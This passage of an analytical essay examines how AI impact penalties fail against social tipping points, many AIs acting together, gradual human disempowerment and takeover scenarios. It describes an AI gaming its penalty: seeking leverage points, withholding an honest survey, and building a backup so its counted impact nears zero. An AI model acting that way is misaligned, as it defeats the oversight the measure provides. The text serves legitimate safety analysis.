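|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 6 | 4% | 10% |
| 8 | 4% | 16% |
| 9 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 11 | 4% | 94% |

The average threshold is the same in both villages, so letters that made some people slightly more attached to the festival and others slightly less could turn the first village into the second without changing the average attachment measured in a survey. The collapse is also much faster than any change the AI made directly. Even if the AI acted only once, at the start, a review after six months would show a modest decline, and five months later the festival would be almost over.

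An AI could avoid this by projecting the consequences of each letter far enough ahead, but only if it counted the festival and predicted the villagers' behaviour correctly.

### Why most small pushes fade

The riot of 100 is fragile. When Granovetter's team simulated that crowd with people giving extra weight to what their friends did, usually only one person rioted, because the chain of people joining in broke somewhere. The crowd that had originally produced one rioter was much more stable, and giving friends extra weight rarely raised its total above five or ten.

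Chance has a similar effect. Suppose a city's people are spread evenly across thresholds from 0 to 99 per cent, with 1 per cent of them at each. A random crowd of 100 then has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody who would start a riot, and a further 14 per cent chance of including one person who would start and nobody who would join a lone rioter. So about half of such crowds produce at most one rioter.

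Real people are also less consistent than those in Granovetter's model. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who acted against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average, using the bell curve at its critical spread of 12.2. Without this randomness, a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With it, participation spread to practically everyone within 25 rounds in groups of 100, and in about 10 rounds in groups of 1,000. It kept spreading because, when the person who should have acted next was missing, someone else eventually acted by chance.

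These results come only from simulations, but they change the worry about a single letter. In a large society close to a threshold, some other accident would probably have started the change if the letter hadn't, so the letter may only make the festival end sooner than it would have without the AI. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that random behaviour could start cascades in groups with too few willing starters, so counting a society's radicals can underestimate how close it is to sudden change.

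### What people hide from one another

Whether a person's threshold is met depends on how many others seem to have joined, and people often conceal what they think. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) used this to explain why major revolutions take nearly everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government that seems unshakeable can therefore lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size, even if trivial events caused the rise.

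Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin was saying he would never live to see the great revolution. He also gave the Iranian Revolution and the Arab Spring as examples. Such cases are easy to pick afterwards, because nobody keeps a list of the unpopular governments that survived trivial events. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* tested Kuran's reasoning in a computer model. With some refinements, the theory reproduced a pattern of rare but sweeping cascades. The model also varied how much each citizen knew about the state of the whole system. An AI that selects news or search results can change how much people know about this without arguing for anything.

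Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured hidden preferences on a smaller scale in *Misperceived Social Norms*, questioning about 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the true level of support in their group. Among those men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

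Because the choice was random, the information fairly clearly caused the difference. It was also true, and it helped the men act on a view they already held. A large response to a small push can therefore free people from a norm that few of them want. If most villagers attended the festival only because they thought their neighbours would mind if they didn't, publishing an honest survey might end it. An AI penalised for the size of social changes would then have a reason not to publish the survey.

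### Overturning a convention in the laboratory

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody knew the group's size or saw other pairs' choices, but every group soon settled on one name.

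The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 per cent or more, most people switched. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent converted between 72 and 100 per cent of the others. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

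In a country of ten million adults, a quarter of the population would be 2.5 million people who never waver, which is not a small push. The experiment supports the worry about small pushes only where a minority is already so close to the critical size that a few more people would be enough to reach it. An AI might supply those few online with little effort, because one system can run many accounts. Centola and colleagues point to reports that the Chinese government already pays people to post anonymously and shift the tone of online discussion.

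Language models form conventions too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with groups of 24 to 200 copies of a model. Paired copies each chose a name from a shared list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. The copies remembered only their own recent games and weren't told they were part of a larger group. They still settled on a common name, and groups could strongly favour one name even when a copy tested alone showed no preference.

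The researchers then added copies that always chose another name. A large enough minority of these copies overturned the convention, and how large it had to be depended on the model and on how strongly the group favoured the existing name. So testing one copy of the ministry's AI for bias wouldn't reveal every habit that many copies might develop together. But these models had only points at stake and no families or memories of childhood festivals, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily people give up a custom.

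### How often real norms tip

Centola and colleagues warn that the critical minority isn't 25 per cent in every setting. Their participants had a financial reason to use the same name as the majority and little reason to care which name that was. In a version of their model where people favoured the established convention, the critical minority was only slightly larger. That result may hold for a mild preference, but some people would keep a custom even if everyone around them gave it up.

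*Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) studied 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira and found that the share of families who practised cutting took many values between almost none and nearly all. Many campaigners had treated cutting as a convention that families follow because other families do, and expected a whole community to abandon it once enough families had stopped. If they were right, nearly all or almost none of the families in each community should practise it. Families in Gezira instead seemed to differ in what they wanted, and to be only partly influenced by their neighbours.

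Even a norm that depends on other people's behaviour can be hard to change. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes small laboratory societies where following the old norm gradually became worse for most people. Many societies kept it anyway, because anyone who abandoned it first faced a penalty for being different. In some versions the participants chose the penalty themselves, and they set it too high.

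Researchers also disagree about how widely the idea of tipping applies. In *Social Tipping Points Everywhere?*, Milkoreit (2023) argues that researchers use the label too freely, often without showing that a change had the features that distinguish tipping from other rapid change. Guilbeault and colleagues accept that a quarter of a population or less can tip a norm, but add that the thresholds "remain methodologically debated". The experiments make it hard to deny that some conventions can tip. Nobody knows what share of a country's customs resemble the names in Centola's game and what share resemble the norm in Gezira, so a designer can't assume that a small step is harmless just because most are.

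### What AI has measurably changed so far

The clearest changes are in vocabulary. In *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) used more than 15 million biomedical abstracts to compare how often each word appeared in 2024 with what earlier years would have predicted. From the sudden excess of words that chatbots favour, such as "delves", they estimated that people had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. The timing leaves little doubt that language models caused the excess, but the estimate is of texts that a model helped to write, so it doesn't show that scientists themselves now think or speak differently.

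Speech is a better test of that. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some words typical of ChatGPT up to about 50 per cent more often than before. The researchers didn't know which speakers had used a chatbot, and some may have read from a chatbot-written script. The result suggests that people are picking up the words, but doesn't establish it.

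Experiments have shown that small suggestions from AI can make people's writing less varied as a group. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and randomly gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with help as better, especially those by less creative writers. But stories written with one AI idea were about 11 per cent more similar to one another than stories written without help. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied 118 Indian and American writers. Automatic suggestions made the two groups' essays more alike, mainly because the Indians' writing moved towards American styles.

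In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered about a 5 per cent narrower range of topics. These are correlations, and scientists who choose AI may already work in crowded fields with plenty of data. Many of the papers also used older kinds of AI than chatbots.

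Small biases can also grow when people and machines learn from each other. Guilbeault and colleagues cite an experiment by Glickman and Sharot (2025), who asked people whether rows of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time, and an AI trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time. When new participants saw that AI's judgements, their rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50 to 56 per cent, and they underestimated its influence on them. The experiment demonstrates that the AI's judgements caused the change, but only for a kind of judgement that matters little to most people.

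These measured effects are all modest, and most concern style. None of the studies found that AI had pushed a norm people cared about past a tipping point, though they weren't designed to detect that.

### Effects beyond a campaign's aim

Guilbeault and colleagues use almost the same example as the ministry's. They warn that an AI that promotes vaccines may inadvertently change what people think about medical authority, scientific expertise and their responsibility to one another, with consequences far beyond the campaign. They give no measurements. The risk is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that an AI has caused such changes.

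A human campaign provides some evidence. In 2011 Pakistanis learnt that the CIA had used a vaccination programme as cover to get information about one household in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines in general. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children of different ages in different districts and found that vaccination rates then fell most where Islamist parties had the most support. The trust plan carries a similar danger, because it could run quietly for fourteen years and then, in the week a newspaper discovered it, lose most of the trust it had built.

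### Finding a threshold in order to avoid it

Andreoni and colleagues' threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a laboratory society would abandon its norm. The researchers had set everyone's payoffs themselves, so they knew almost exactly what each person stood to gain or lose. The ministry's AI would have to estimate this, and the estimate has to be very good. If the true spread of thresholds is 12 points, and villagers misjudge their own by about 5 points in random directions, the spread in their answers will be

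√(12² + 5²) = 13

The survey would then make a safe festival look close to collapse. Cautious, average-sounding answers would cause the opposite mistake.

Some social outcomes may be unpredictable even with good data. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people download songs by little-known bands. They divided those who could see earlier download counts into eight separate "worlds". One song came first in one world and fortieth out of 48 in another. Better information about the songs or the listeners' tastes wouldn't have helped anyone predict which world would favour it.

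Larger patterns are easier to predict. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3, a language model trained on text from before the pandemic, predicted how Republicans and Democrats would later view vaccine mandates. An AI that talks privately with millions of people might also learn what they hide from pollsters and neighbours, which would remove part of the difficulty Kuran described.

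The ministry could test the letters in a few villages first, but one trial without a cascade would prove little. If each village were a random sample like Granovetter's crowds, about half would show no cascade. The chance of seeing no cascade in five villages would be only about 3 per cent, so five trials would be much more informative. However, a cascade in any of them might end that village's festival.

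An AI can try to avoid thresholds by leaving a wide margin, but it has to do so for every custom its work might affect, including those nobody has listed, whereas an AI that wants to use a threshold needs to find only one. Knowing where thresholds lie helps with both, and a badly designed limit encourages the AI to use them. Suppose the AI could raise uptake equally well with 1,000 letters to ordinary villagers or with 10 letters to people whose example the others would follow. If it loses 0.05 points for each letter, it loses 50 points under the first plan and half a point under the second. A penalty on the AI's own actions therefore rewards it for finding the place where a small push has the largest effect.

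Such knowledge can also do good. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people and raised cooperation across the whole network. The ministry might welcome this method for vaccination if the ministry knew what the AI was doing and people had agreed to it.

The AI needs these forecasts to count the social response in its penalty, so designers can't solve the problem by keeping it ignorant. They could require it to report every threshold it finds, so that parliament could decide whether to go near it. But publishing the forecast might change what happens. If villagers read that their festival would collapse if one more family stopped attending, some might make sure to attend, while others might no longer see any reason to go.

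## Whether many restrained systems add up to a restrained whole

The villagers would also deal with AIs other than the ministry's. A hospital chain's AI might book their appointments, a school's AI might teach their children, and a newspaper's AI might choose what they read. Each could make the clinic seem slightly more normal than the healer without exceeding its own limit on impact, but their combined effect could still end the festivals.

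A critic raised this kind of worry in 2018, after Turner published his criteria for a good impact measure. The critic expected AI to make the world change faster and grow more complicated, until people could no longer follow events and needed AI to get anything done. People wouldn't feel able to pause because they wouldn't trust others to pause too. The world would gradually go wrong over a few months or years.

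The critic asked in what sense such a future has a higher impact than the one people want. People hope that AI will help them enforce agreements on dangerous technology, improve their institutions and build safer AI, all of which would change the world a great deal. A limit on impact strict enough to prevent the drift might also stop AI from helping in these ways. The critic thought low impact would suit a world that had already agreed not to transform itself with AI and only feared doing so by accident, but considered such an agreement unlikely.

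Turner replied that limits would slow things down, since no single agent could push the world far in any direction or surprise people by suddenly becoming powerful. He added that under a good measure, the combined effect of many agents should not exceed the sum of their impact budgets. He also hoped that low impact would make it safe to build oracles, AIs that only answer questions, which could help people solve the remaining safety problems. He admitted that this use of oracles would not obviously be low impact.

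### When each AI's share counts as nothing

Armstrong noticed a simple case in which the combined impact of two AIs exceeds the sum of the impacts they each count. The AIs have the same task and normally split the work, but if either stops, the other does all of it. Each AI compares the world in which it works with the world in which it does nothing. These are nearly identical, because the other AI would have finished the job, so each counts its own impact as close to zero.

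Suppose the ministry gives the trust plan to two AIs on these terms, and after fifteen years trust in certain newspapers has risen by 30 points. If only one of the AIs had been there, trust would still have risen by 30 points, so their measured impacts add up to zero.

An AI could create this situation on purpose by building its own backup, much as it might build a subagent. It can also arise without planning when several companies compete to provide the same service, since each can truthfully claim that a rival would have provided it instead.

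Armstrong and Levinstein saw that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and they suggested making each AI indifferent to the others. If each of the ministry's two AIs calculated as if the other were switched off, both would count the full 30 points. But Armstrong and Levinstein called this a patch for one particular problem, and it fails to count the impact in their own asteroid example. Alice and Bob each assume that the other is off, so each expects the laser to miss and counts no impact when it hits. The designers wanted that result, but two halves of a harmful plan could escape the penalty in the same way.

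| What the change requires | Impact each AI counts if it assumes the other is working | Impact each AI counts if it assumes the other is off | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either AI alone | None | Full | Full |
| Both AIs | Full | None | Full |

A designer could make each AI calculate its impact twice, once assuming the other AIs act and once assuming they don't, and use the larger figure. That works for two AIs but not for many. Suppose a village abandons its festival if at least 51 of its 100 household assistants suggest doing something else that day, and 60 of them do. The other 59 would still have ended the festival if any one of the 60 had kept quiet, and no assistant could have ended it alone. Each assistant's impact is therefore zero by both calculations. To measure their combined effect, somebody would have to compare the village with all 60 suggestions to the village with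 none, which requires knowing what every company's assistants are doing.

### Adding up small shifts

Even when the combined effect stays within the sum of the budgets, the sum may be too large. Suppose 100 AI systems each shift public opinion on some question by 0.1 points. If they all push in the same direction, opinion moves by 10 points. If each is equally likely to push either way, regardless of what the others do, most of the pushes cancel out and the total is typically about

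0.1 × √100 = 1 point

Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between. If N systems each push by an amount s, and the correlation between any two of them is r, the typical total (its root mean square) is

s × √(N + N(N − 1)r)

The table applies this formula to the 100 systems, and then to 10,000 systems that each push one-hundredth as hard.

| Correlation | 100 systems, 0.1 points each | 10,000 systems, 0.001 points each |
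|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Dividing the work among more systems makes their independent pushes nearly cancel out, but it hardly reduces the total push if the systems share even a slight bias.

Copies of one model are probably closer to the bottom of the table, because they share the same training and so many of the same habits. They can also develop new habits together, as in the naming game. But copies often work for people who disagree. If two rival parties write their leaflets with the same model, the arguments may largely cancel out, but any habits of style or blind spots the model brings to both will remain. The safe budget depends heavily on the correlation a regulator assumes for a whole country, and it's hard to say what that should be.

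Each system's budget also depends on how many systems there are. If a country can tolerate a shift of 5 points and the systems all push the same way, 100 systems can have 0.05 points each, but 1,000 can have only 0.005 each. Turner's budgets apply to individual agents, so somebody else would have to count the agents and limit their number.

### How people could lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control of their society even if every AI did what its owners asked. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because none of them can run without people. Voting and boycotts also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

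In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore mostly make things for people who earn their money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which leaves fewer people able to do those jobs and makes the switch to AI more likely.

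In a mild version of this future, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a severe version, they can't afford land or energy because AI businesses outbid them. Owning shares may not protect people's influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison to the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

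Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so customs that badly damaged a community tended to die out with it. This limited how harmful a custom could become. If AI systems create, select and pass on most of a culture, harmful ideas could keep spreading even as the people who hold them suffer. AI could also develop such ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

Older cultures might survive without much influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now have better tools for making and sharing their art, although their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The village festivals could survive in the same way. AI might help the villagers make finer costumes and reach a worldwide audience, but the festivals might no longer affect how anyone lives.

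States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army, and officials or soldiers can refuse an order. A government funded by taxes from AI companies that used AI for administration and security would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to the public.

Using one of these systems to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

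An impact measure would probably miss most of the combined effect of many restrained systems. Suppose a restrained AI takes over the work of one clerk. The economy barely changes, and if the AI had refused the work, a competitor's AI would have done it. This is Armstrong's problem with two AIs, repeated across an economy. AUP would penalise a system for gaining a lot of power, but here no single system has to gain much.

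Kulveit and colleagues rely on argument and historical comparison. The doubtful step in their argument is from "institutions no longer need people" to "institutions no longer serve them". Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners vote and have children who work and pay taxes. No country has yet had to look after a population whose work it didn't need at all.

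Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. That is a personal judgement, and the history of oil states can't confirm such a figure.

### Many small disruptions and one large shock

The society that Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep running smoothly with nobody in charge. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, expects a more violent ending. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse permanently. She compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

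Her main scenario takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments start to riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

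A simple model illustrates how such weakness can build up unnoticed. Suppose each failure causes further failures that are k times as large. A shock of size 1 then does total damage of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the total damage from a shock is 2. If 100 AI systems each raise k by 0.004, k reaches 0.9 and the total becomes 10. Nothing looks different on a normal day, but the next shock does five times as much damage as it would have before. The first system adds 0.016 to the damage, while the last adds 0.38, about 24 times as much, by doing the same thing. An impact measure would detect either effect only if it simulated a shock. A fair limit for the first system would be far too generous for the last.

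One objection to the hypothesis is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more connected, and that Covid-19 spread from one region to disrupt the whole world. But connections can also help countries recover, as when they shared vaccines and research during the pandemic. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to test her model with simulations. She wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

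Her scenario is less relevant to restrained AI than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because hers includes hacking, AI-designed pathogens and military attacks. A system with a working limit on its impact would refuse to help with any of these. The slow loss of resilience is more relevant, because well-behaved systems could cause it too.

### Whether people would push back

Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts treat people as onlookers. In his view, the accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could stop the decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising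 than the machine-breakers were.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese government controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures. Within each country, people who work for AI companies or love their AI companions might defend the technology, while those who had lost jobs or resented being steered might fight it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists. People who believed a forecast of disempowerment could then keep it from coming true.

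The criticism is only partly fair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it, and answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others and that AI could help a state suppress protest. But neither paper examines in any detail how resistance might succeed. The argument that people may not notice a change in their own culture is also insufficient, because they would certainly notice losing their jobs.

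The historical examples don't show that resistance would work. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and Britain went on to mechanise both industries. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios could last a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

His alternative is hardly better for anyone who wants to avoid drastic social change, because it replaces a slow decline with possible revolutions and wars. Restrained systems could help provoke those too. People would be reacting to AI in general and to what they expected it to become, so no single system's penalty would cover the effect. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to keep their AI in a sealed box, where people couldn't tell whether it was on, so that its existence alone would have no visible effect, but nobody could do that with an entire industry.

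### Whether slow change leaves time to adapt

Others see gradual change as a reason for hope. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that AI would transform the world bit by bit and that people would soon treat each new wonder as routine. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would grow rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never have afforded before. Although he expected the changes to be gradual, he thought they would add up to something big within a few decades.

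The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to use them. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because people are rightly cautious where mistakes can kill. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads similarly, people will have time to see problems and respond.

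Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow change can still do harm. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as inequality, job losses and declining trust deserve more attention than a sudden takeover. They want governments to invest in resilience so that society can absorb many kinds of shocks. That investment would also help against the loss of resilience that worries Kasirzadeh.

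Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the pace much less weight. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, from the book's website, summarizes their view as "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways." Dangerous AI might arrive in six months, or progress might stall for six years and then take another six to produce it. Either way, they expect AI to keep improving after people can no longer keep up, and to gain increasing power. Once some group of AI systems could take the planet's resources for itself, they think people would survive and flourish only if part of that group cared deeply about them.

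Whether a slower pace helps depends partly on how fast people can adapt. Suppose a country can find new work for 3 per cent of its workers each year. If AI displaces 2 per cent a year, the country can keep up indefinitely. If AI displaces 4 per cent, a tenth of the workforce will be waiting for new jobs after ten years. Slowing the rate from 4 to 3.5 per cent only delays that backlog from the tenth year to the twentieth.

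Losing influence is different from losing jobs, because people can adapt to it without getting any of it back. If they handed AI another 2 per cent of their society's important decisions each year, they might find every step comfortable, but after 40 years AI would be making 80 per cent of those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI and to spend more of their working time supervising it. If they are right, the handover would stop well short of 80 per cent.

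Extra time could still change the outcome if people used it to learn how to build AI that reliably cares about them, or to agree to stop before the dangerous stage. Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their reply that AI development doesn't stop, so they leave open how much a slower pace would improve the chances of an agreement to stop.

### What happens to a developer that holds back

Competition makes it harder for developers to agree to restrain their AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI make more decisions on its own, because people are slower and cost more than AI. A developer whose AI pauses for approval, or refuses plans with large side effects, would face a similar disadvantage.

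Suppose restrained systems do 90 per cent of a country's AI work at first, and their work doubles every two years. Unrestrained systems do the other 10 per cent, but their work doubles every year. After ten years, the restrained share has fallen to about 22 per cent, even though no restrained system has broken its limit and the amount of work they do has grown 32-fold.

Developers have good reasons to prevent side effects that hurt their customers, since a company would pay extra for an AI that never deleted its files or made unauthorised purchases. They have much less reason to prevent side effects that hurt other people. For example, the hospital chain loses nothing when a festival ends, and it may gain patients.

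A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They also want governments to track AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI. Governments could use these figures to detect a combined effect that no single system's penalty would capture. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also proposes doing much of the work outside the AI systems, by managing how society adopts them and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

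Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. Countries face the same temptation, and if only some of them accept limits, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones whose people have the least influence.
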